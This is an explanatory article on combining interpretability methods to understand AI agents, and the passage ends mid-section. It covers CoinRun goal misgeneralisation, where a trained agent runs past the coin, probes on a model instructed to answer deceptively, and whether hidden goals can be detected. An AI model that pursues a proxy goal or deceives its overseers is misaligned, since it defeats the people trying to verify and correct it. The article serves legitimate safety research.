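# Combining Partial Interpretability Methods to Understand AI Agents

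## What does an interpretability method assume about an agent?

Interpretability research studies how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs. Developers write the training procedure that sets a neural network's numerical weights, often billions of them, but nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Researchers have built many tools for recovering that rule or parts of it. These tools are all partial methods, meaning that researchers can use each one to answer only some questions about a system, and the answers are sound only if certain assumptions about the system hold. Applying these methods to AI agents requires more assumptions, because an agent acts repeatedly and each action changes what it observes next.

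### The loop that makes a system an agent

An AI agent repeatedly observes its environment, combines the observation with whatever is in its memory, and chooses an action, which partly determines its next observation. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Suppose the environment is in state $s_t$ at step $t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ of that state, its policy $\pi(a \mid o_t)$ gives a probability to every available action $a$, and the agent draws one action from these probabilities. The state dynamics $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ then fix how likely each next state is; in a video game they are simply the game's program. Many training algorithms add a value function, an estimate of the reward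 still to come:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In actor-critic training, the policy is the "actor" and the value function is the "critic". The critic's estimates guide changes to the policy during training, but the finished agent chooses its actions using only the policy. A correct explanation of the critic can therefore still give the wrong idea of what the agent will do.

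Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent for which this loop is nearly as simple as possible. It plays the video game CoinRun from a single image of 64 by 64 pixels, with nine possible actions and no memory. A still image does not show motion, so the game paints the player's speed into a corner of the picture. Many of the agent's rare failures happen because it has no memory. For example, when a moving enemy briefly covers a buzzsaw, nothing in the policy's input indicates that the buzzsaw is there. Other agents do have memory, such as the Minecraft agent in *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which has six seconds of it yet stays on course through tasks of three to ten minutes.

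A language-model agent runs the same loop in text. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system built around a language model, with perception, memory, tools and a cycle of action and feedback. The model reads its instructions, the record of earlier steps and the latest tool results, then writes text. Ordinary software turns that text into a search, a file edit or a command, and adds the result to the model's input. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements, a memory that outlasts any single input and the ability to act unprompted. Strictly speaking, the agent's policy includes both the model and the surrounding software, because the software determines what the model reads. A complete account of the model's computation at one step would still leave out the files, the tools and the earlier steps. For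 this reason, Zhu and colleagues argue that methods designed for static models fit agents poorly.

### The agent that ran past the coin

One of the best-known experiments on what an agent has learned also used CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and other hazards, and finishes by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but its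 behaviour there serves some goal other than the rewarded one.

The failure comes from the training levels, where running right also gets the agent the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent did far better on the altered levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to train an agent that collects them anywhere.

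It is harder to say how completely the original agent disregards the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude script that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the gap. Langosco and colleagues used a stricter comparison, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the real coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have kept some influence on its path.

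"It runs right" is ambiguous, because the agent might be moving right or heading for the tall wall that ends each level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The value function's estimate, however, peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

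### What each family of methods can find out

An explanation needs a target question that states exactly what to explain, whether one action, a habit, or a computation inside the network. "Why does the agent run right?" is too vague, as the permeable wall example showed. The main families of interpretability methods differ in the target questions they suit, the access they require, and what must be true for their answers to hold.

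| Family | Question it answers | Access it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | What does the agent do in situations that the investigator chooses? | Control of the environment | The tested situations resemble the untested ones that matter |
| Surrogate models | Which simpler rule reproduces the agent's actions? | Recorded observations and actions, or the chance to query the policy | A rule that fits the recorded cases also fits the others |
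| Feature attribution | Which parts of this input contributed most to this output? | Gradients, or repeated runs on altered inputs | Separate parts of the input have separate contributions, and altering the input reveals them |
| Probes | Can an observer read a chosen concept from the network's activations? | Activations and labelled examples | The investigator has chosen a concept that matters to the network |
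| Sparse autoencoders | Which recurring elements make up the activations? | Activations from many inputs | Concepts correspond to directions, and only a few are active at once |
| Activation patching and circuit tracing | Which internal parts change the output, and through which connections? | The ability to read and overwrite activations | The altered network still works in its normal way |
| The agent's own account | What reasons does the agent give for its action? | The agent's text output | The account draws on the computation that produced the action |

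Behavioural tests, such as the permeable wall test or moving the coin, don't require looking inside the network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have changed the agent's behaviour. The CoinRun agent would still run to the right if it were guaranteed the coin, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent with more varied training does adapt when the coin moves.

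An investigator makes a surrogate model by recording many of the agent's observations and actions and fitting a simpler model to them, such as a decision tree that branches on the distance to the nearest obstacle, wall or coin. If all the recordings come from ordinary CoinRun levels, a tree that uses the distance to the coin and a tree that omits it can imitate the agent equally well.

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to one output. Its simplest version takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, $\partial V / \partial x_i$, which measures how sensitive the value estimate is to a small change in pixel $i$. Langosco and colleagues made such maps for the critic, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important, and that the coin might matter too. The direction of the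 effect was also hard to interpret, because deadly buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate.

The remaining methods for neural networks work on activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the network processes an input. To train a probe, one would save the activations $h$ from many CoinRun frames, label each frame by whether the coin is to the left of the player, and fit weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ predicts the label, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies probes to an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, training them on about 107,000 recorded steps and testing them on 26,000. An accurate probe on the CoinRun agent would show that the coin's position can be read from the activations, but not that the policy uses it.

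A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do without the list. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a code $z$ whose entries are mostly zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that code, so that every entry of $z$ stands for one recurring direction in the activations. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the technique to agents. The training objective there is

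$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises codes with high activity. In the last term, which has weight $\alpha = 0.1$, $G$ predicts the agent's action scores $\ell$ from the code. This encourages the code to keep information relevant to behaviour. On the CoinRun agent, such a network might yield one direction for coins and another for end walls. It might equally yield a single direction for "coin beside wall", because the two always appeared together in training.

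In activation patching, the investigator runs the CoinRun agent on a frame with a coin behind the player and on the same frame without the coin, copies one layer's activations from one run into the other, and measures how the probability of each move changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a language-model example of what patching can miss. Patching between "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" identifies the components behind the switch from Paris to Rome, but does not explain why the answer is a city in both cases. Circuit tracing extends the procedure to connections to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and links that together contribute to a behaviour.

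The CoinRun agent outputs only moves, so it cannot describe what it is doing. A language-model agent can write out its reasoning before it acts, or answer questions afterwards. If one had played the original levels, it might have written that it was going for the coin, and nothing it did on those levels would have contradicted that. Trusting such statements depends on what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can report on internal states that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. The survey finds support for the hypothesis in some tasks and failures in others.

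### When do two findings really conflict?

Two findings about one agent often look contradictory when they answer different questions. Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their CoinRun agent that detects coins, and found that coins contribute to its value estimate. On levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, the same network still runs there. These findings are compatible because the attribution result concerns the value function on ordinary levels, while the running concerns the policy on altered ones. They appear to conflict if a reader takes both as answers to "does the agent care about the coin?"

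Findings can also describe an agent at different levels of detail. "It moves right unless something blocks it" summarises thousands of episodes, while a circuit for jumping over a saw describes what a few layers do on a few frames. If both are true, the detailed description should imply the coarse one, at least approximately, and a mismatch means that one of them contains an error. Checking this is laborious. Barez and colleagues point out that most current circuit methods explain how a model produces one particular word or word fragment, and that behaviour over many steps remains hard to summarise.

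A genuine conflict needs incompatible assumptions about the same thing. Langosco and colleagues set up such a contest in order to define goal misgeneralisation formally. They compare two models of a path $\tau$ through an environment. The "agent" model treats the path as the pursuit of some goal $R$; the "device" model treats it as the output of a fixed table $d$ that maps what lies directly ahead to a move. Each model averages over the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are beforehand:

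$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

One test in a small grid world used paths that headed for the goal's former location. Their negative log probability, where lower is better, was 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model, so they counted as goal-directed even though the goal was the wrong one. Other paths wandered at random unless they happened upon a familiar route. These scored 72 under the agent model and 69 under the device model, which favours the device model.

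This comparison can be settled because both models assign a probability to the same path. However, the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments, and it requires a list of possible goals in advance, which is hard to draw up. Competing descriptions of a network's internals usually have no common measure of this kind. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among the activations. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite networks that represent information in other ways. Suppose one analysis of the CoinRun agent reported a single "coin" direction and another reported that the coin's position follows a curve through several dimensions. These would be conflicting descriptions of the same activations, and wording the question more carefully would not reconcile them.

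### Why there is no answer key

Such a disagreement is hard to settle because investigators can't easily judge an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the system computes. They can easily judge its plausibility, whether it makes sense to a person. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the two are often hard to tell apart, and they list convincing interpretations that later proved false.

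For most networks, no answer key exists. A researcher may have every weight and be able to rerun the network on any input, but still lack a verified translation of those numbers into terms a person can use. Training does not supply one, and the reward function is not a substitute. In CoinRun, the researchers knew the reward exactly, but inferring the agent's goal from it would have been wrong.

The exceptions are networks whose mechanism researchers built in deliberately. They can set the weights of a tiny network by hand, compile a short program into weights, or train a network to follow a causal structure they have chosen. If a method fails to recover the known mechanism in such a network, the method is demonstrably faulty, but success doesn't show that it would work on a network that learned freely, which may be organised quite differently. Sharkey and colleagues caution that methods developed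 on toy models may not carry over to realistic settings.

With an ordinary agent, then, the evidence for faithfulness is indirect. An explanation should predict what the agent will do in a new situation, or what will happen after a change to its weights. Hilton and colleagues tested the second kind of prediction on their CoinRun agent. They found a feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws, edited the weights to disable it, and ran 10,000 levels. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, and the agent's other abilities showed no measurable change. When they instead left the network unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent died by buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels. The feature did help the agent detect buzzsaws, but the network evidently had other ways of detecting them that the analysis had not found.

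## Why can no single method explain an agent completely?

Hilton and colleagues might have found the other ways their CoinRun agent detects buzzsaws if they had done more work with the same method. Other gaps remain however long an investigator uses one method, because the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Behavioural evidence, probes, circuits and attribution scores all have this problem, though for different reasons.

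### One behaviour, many computations and goals

The logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Only four combinations of inputs are possible, so four trials show everything that a system computing XOR will ever do, but not how it does it. The system might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence.

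Goals are underdetermined too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$, meaning exactly what the person would do in every situation, and ask whether the observer can work out what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the policy if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can return $\pi$ no matter what reward function it receives.

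Suppose we reduce the CoinRun agent to two situations, coin ahead and coin behind, and two moves, left and right. It always moves right. At least four pairs explain this:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Choose the move with the highest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Move right whatever the reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Choose the move with the lowest reward |
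| Mistaken | 1 for moving towards the coin, 0 otherwise | Assume that the coin is ahead, then choose the move with the highest reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the greedy, indifferent and anti-greedy pairs for any policy. Testing the agent on new levels adds situations to the list, but the same constructions still work. A forum post about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. Either theory is good enough for prediction, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know the agent's goal. Retraining that corrected the mistaken agent's false assumption would produce a coin collector, while the greedy agent has no false assumption to correct.

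Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which pair of planner $p$ and reward function $R$ is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The greedy, indifferent and anti-greedy pairs are close to this minimum because they need only a few instructions beyond the policy. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot separate a goal from its opposite. They conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that a realistic account of a person would need much more information, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price that person will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. The other claims hold for any programming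 language that can express the basic operations briefly.

The strongest reply is that people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observers cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, but once they have them, inferring goals from behaviour works well on many well-specified problems. Investigators of an AI agent also have an advantage over the imagined observer because they can examine and alter the computation that produces the policy.

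### Information that a network holds but may not use

Probing was the main way of examining language networks between 2016 and 2019, and according to Barez and colleagues, research in those years produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. But the presence of information does not establish that a network uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues investigated this question in *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it output "True" or "False". A linear probe on the activations of layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

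The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the same activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features twice. The probe ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$; a high value means the probe is sensitive to that feature. The gradient ranking measured how strongly a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Still, most of the features to which the probe is most sensitive are not among those to which the model's answer is most sensitive.

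Gradients are only estimates, so the researchers also removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and strength of activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
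| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model kept giving valid answers, so the flips do not come from a broken network. Removing the features at the top of the probe ranking changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the shared features, yet it flipped half as many answers. A separate check ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The gap in flipped answers was narrower there, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and features high on the probe ranking alone flipping 8.5%.

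The probe's direction does have a causal effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed all of it from the activations, 18.1% of answers flipped. But the geometry of the probe's weights was a poor guide to which features carry that effect, and taking into account how strongly each feature fires fixed most of this problem. The gradient ranking alone was no better than the probe ranking alone, but the features that scored well on both did about twice as well as the top of either list. Still, these shared features were not a switch for deception. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

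These results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. A second type of probe, logistic regression, kept a training accuracy of at least 98% at every strength of regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. But the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely between the weakest and the strongest penalty. The features the probe appeared to rely on therefore depended on the researcher's choice of penalty, which is a reason to be cautious when interpreting a probe's weights.

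### Thousands of circuits that pass the same tests

Interventions inside a network can show that a circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own and that each of its parts does what the explanation requires. This establishes how the network works only if the explanation is identifiable, meaning that no other explanation fits the same evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

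Their first network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways, following the field's two main strategies. One strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. The researchers listed every possible circuit, ran each with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that gave the right answer on all the test data. For each circuit they kept, they looked for every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, where the activations going into and out of a neuron always matched the gate's inputs and output. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each.

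The other strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might run. The investigator tests each possible match with an intervention, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change to the network's activations, and checking that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

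Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

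The totals are inflated in one respect. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that an investigator who only wants to know the algorithm could ignore. But the two rival algorithms for XOR also both passed, and they conflict over what the network computes.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so we can't directly test how far this carries over to the networks inside current agents. The nearest evidence comes from a somewhat larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This network is still far from a language model trained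 on a vast range of text, and the effect of training on several gates suggests that a network trained on more tasks may have fewer alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might fade in larger networks, but argue that someone would have to show why.

Some researchers doubt that an explanation needs to be unique. In their view, it is enough that an explanation predicts behaviour and allows people to control it. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. This argument is good when the purpose is control under familiar conditions. It is weaker when an investigator wants to know whether an agent is pursuing a hidden goal, because two explanations that fit every tested input equally well may differ on whether the agent has such a goal. Researchers who want a unique explanation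 need stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every part of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues also point to a proposal from cognitive neuroscience to trust an explanation only after it has passed several different kinds of test.

### What an attribution score leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on a large class of attribution methods, which includes two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods compare the input in question with a baseline, such as a black image or a sample of the training data. The theorem covers any method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on the baseline:

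$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Many people use such scores to answer questions about small changes, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased a little, or whether the output depends on that feature at all. The theorem applies to these questions under two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the small range under study, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any two rival accounts of how the model behaves near the input, no test that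 uses only the attribution scores can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing.

Suppose an agent's value estimate depends on a single feature, the distance to an obstacle. The estimate is 2 at the baseline distance and 5 at the current one, so completeness requires the feature's score to equal the difference, 3. The score is 3 whether the estimate is still rising at the current distance or peaked earlier and is now falling, so it can't be used to determine whether a slightly larger distance would raise the estimate. The proof for more features is similar. For any local behaviour and any score, one can construct a model that has both by adjusting what the model does far from the input.

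The theorem's guarantee covers all models in the class, including contrived ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance when each pixel counted as a feature. Agents that play from a screen, such as the CoinRun agent, also take images as input, so they fall in the group where the methods did worse.

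Linear models are an exception, because all of these methods recover their behaviour exactly. The gradient is also reliable for any model if the changes are small enough, but it is much less informative about large changes, such as removing a coin from the screen.

Features that always occur together, such as the coin and the end wall in the original CoinRun levels, cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently.

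Bilodeau and colleagues propose giving up on a general-purpose score and instead answering one precisely stated question at a time by running the model many times. For example, an investigator may want to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives.

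### Which causal claims each kind of evidence supports

These failures share the mistake of collecting one kind of evidence and drawing a conclusion that needs another. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The paper's running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

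| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | An observer can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model computes refusal here, or uses this information at all |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
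| Counterfactual | The model complied with this particular prompt; what change would have made it refuse? | A claim about this one run | What would happen on any other input |

Probes and the descriptions researchers give to sparse autoencoder features are based on observation. Activation patching and feature removal intervene inside the network. Moving the coin in CoinRun intervenes on the input instead, so it shows what in the environment affects the agent but not the internal mechanism.

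People often claim more from a well-run intervention than it supports. If patching a component changes the output, changing that component is sufficient to change the behaviour. The component may still be unnecessary, because another pathway could produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what would stay the same if the component were absent. For one step of a network without randomness, much of this is easy, since an investigator can rerun the same input with the component removed. An agent's whole episode is harder because a different action leads to different observations, and chance may affect both the environment and the choice of action. The question "Would the agent have died here without this feature?" has a definite answer only if the investigator also fixes every random draw.

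Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. A typical example is a claim, based on probing, about what a model "encodes". Language models did most of the classification under human oversight, and verbs such as "encodes" counted as strong causal claims even where authors may have meant something weaker. The figure therefore measures loose wording and does not imply that half the findings are false.

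Some researchers would rather drop such distinctions and judge a method by whether it helps with a useful test task. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if the task rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere. This again requires some identifiability, though how much depends on the purpose. Steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while editing a single fact requires the exact direction.

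### Which limits would more data or computing power remove?

Repeated runs can remove the attribution limit for questions about one or a few features. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so checking every joint change to the thousands of pixels on a game screen is impractical, though possible in principle. Similarly, more tests reduce uncertainty about what an agent does in untested situations, but no finite number covers every situation it could meet.

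Showing that a model uses information takes different data from showing that the information can be read from its activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observed activations and outputs do not in general determine what an intervention will do. Activations on ordinary prompts vary in some directions and not in others. If an intervention pushes them in a direction in which they did not vary, two models can match on every observed activation and output and still respond in opposite ways. More prompts help only if they make the activations vary in that direction.

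With access to the network's weights, however, getting the missing information takes little compute. A single backward pass per prompt computes gradients, which estimate the effect of a small intervention. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with a probe by removing single features from four language models. When removing a feature had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the probe, partly because the probe used only the last position in the text and missed features that were active earlier. But when the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient estimates were badly off for most of them.

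More computing power alone does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because a more thorough search with the same criteria turns up more circuits that pass. Only stricter criteria or new kinds of evidence can eliminate any of them. The problem is most extreme for an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has unlimited data about behaviour, and their result on simplicity assumes no limit on computing power. Examining the network's internals adds evidence about how the agent chooses its actions, but calling one part of that computation a goal and another a bias still requires an assumption about what a goal is. Langosco and colleagues made such assumptions when they scored paths under their "agent" model.

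## What happens when several methods are applied to the same agent?

One response to these limits is to use several methods on the same agent, so that each may cover what another misses. Researchers have tried this at length on two agents. Seven techniques applied to a web-browsing agent gave an early warning of a common error and a way to correct most instances of it, but did not explain why the agent makes it. For an agent that plays a puzzle game, the results of probes, interventions and a later study of the network's weights combine into one account of how it plans.

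### A web agent that names missing buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. At each step the model receives the task, a summary of the current page, up to three of its earlier steps and a list of available actions. It writes one sentence of reasoning and then an action, which it must copy from the list. The action includes a selector, text that identifies the button, link or field to use. An action that is not on the list counts as hallucinated. Over 300 episodes on live websites, the agent took 2,071 actions and hallucinated 32.6% of them.

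In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search box that the page did not have, although it could have clicked the "Shop" link. In many of the errors, the agent similarly names a "Search", "Find" or "Explore" element that would suit its task but is not on the page.

The researchers used the logit lens to see when such words first appear inside the model. It passes an intermediate layer's activations directly through the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. This assumes that intermediate layers already represent words roughly as the last layer does. Just before the model wrote the selector's value, the predictions from layers 21 to 27 settled on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore" in hallucinated actions, and on text from the actual page in valid ones. At layer 24, the top prediction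 was often the Chinese word for "search", which the English word later replaced. The model seems to have formed a general intention to search without fitting it to the page. The logit lens does not explain why the list of available actions corrects this intention on some pages and not on others.

### Looking for the parts responsible

If a few components cause the hallucinations, adjusting them should remove the errors. Each layer of the model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately. In 2025, Sun and colleagues traced other hallucinations to feed-forward blocks whose output overwhelms that of the attention heads. Aghzal and colleagues tested this explanation on the web agent by starting from valid actions and disturbing one component at a time, either amplifying a feed-forward block tenfold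 or adding noise to an attention head.

Disturbing most components had little effect, and the errors that did result were unlike the agent's natural ones. For instance, amplifying the block in layer 15 turned a valid selector into a meaningless string of letters and zeros, whereas the agent's natural errors are well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The network needs layer 15 to write a proper selector, but a fault there evidently does not make the agent invent search boxes.

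The researchers then tried dozens of combined adjustments on valid and hallucinated actions. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Valid actions are about twice as common as hallucinated ones, so at these rates the adjustment would fix roughly 60 of the 2,071 actions and break 33. Amplifying the heads of layers 22 and 27 together fixed 5.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 27.6% of valid ones.

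These experiments depend on localizability, the assumption that a small set of components and text positions, within a single step, accounts for the behaviour. Many successful circuit studies used tasks where this holds. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the word "keys" makes the verb plural, and a researcher can change that word alone. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the web agent's errors come from many components working together. This is the most likely explanation, but scaling whole layers is a crude test that could have missed a small mechanism needing a more exact adjustment.

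Activation patching tests which part of the input matters. The researchers took cases where the model wrote "Search", scrambled its activations for one part of the prompt with noise, and then restored the original values a few at a time. Scrambling the task description left the probability of "Search" at 0.67, while scrambling the list of actions reduced it to 0.33. The list therefore contributes to the error, even though it doesn't contain the element the agent names. Restoring the original activations raised the probability by up to 0.36, with the largest increase at layer 27. This is the last layer and feeds directly into the output, so the increase gives little idea of where the error begins.

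Patching also did not identify which property of the list matters. No swap in a list of page elements is as simple as replacing France with Italy in a prompt about capitals. The relevant part of the prompt also varied from case to case. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector value earlier in the episode. Scrambling the list often made no difference in those steps, because the agent could copy the value from the record of its own actions.

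Patching between two separate runs requires prompts that differ in only one respect, but real episodes differ in their tasks, pages and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen and running the step again. The agent then hallucinated in only 38% of cases, and in the rest it picked another valid action. One step later, the paired runs chose the same element only 28.1% of the time, and a measure of word overlap between their pages had fallen from 1 to 0.52.

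Using a fixed baseline assumes stationarity, meaning that the kind of input stays the same from step to step. An agent's own actions break this assumption because they change its later inputs. An investigator can still patch within one step, but copying activations from the third step of one run into the third step of another may mix computations about different pages.

### Predicting and correcting the error

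Probes worked much better. The researchers trained them at each of the 28 layers to separate hallucinated from valid actions, and kept each episode entirely within either the training or the test data. A probe on layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written its sentence of reasoning. This means that the probe scores a step that leads to a hallucination higher than one that leads to a valid action 80% of the time. Probes at the start of the selector did even better, but by then the model has written its reasoning, which may contain clues.

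Aghzal and colleagues interpret the early signal as a commitment to the wrong action. This interpretation conflicts with temporal locality, the assumption that the network represents a decision at the point where the decision becomes visible. However, a probe could score well by recognising pages on which this agent tends to fail, such as pages without a search box. Information that a probe can read may also play no part in the choice of action, as the deception experiment by Tiwari and colleagues showed.

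To test whether the probe's direction affects the output, the researchers used it for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}, \qquad \hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

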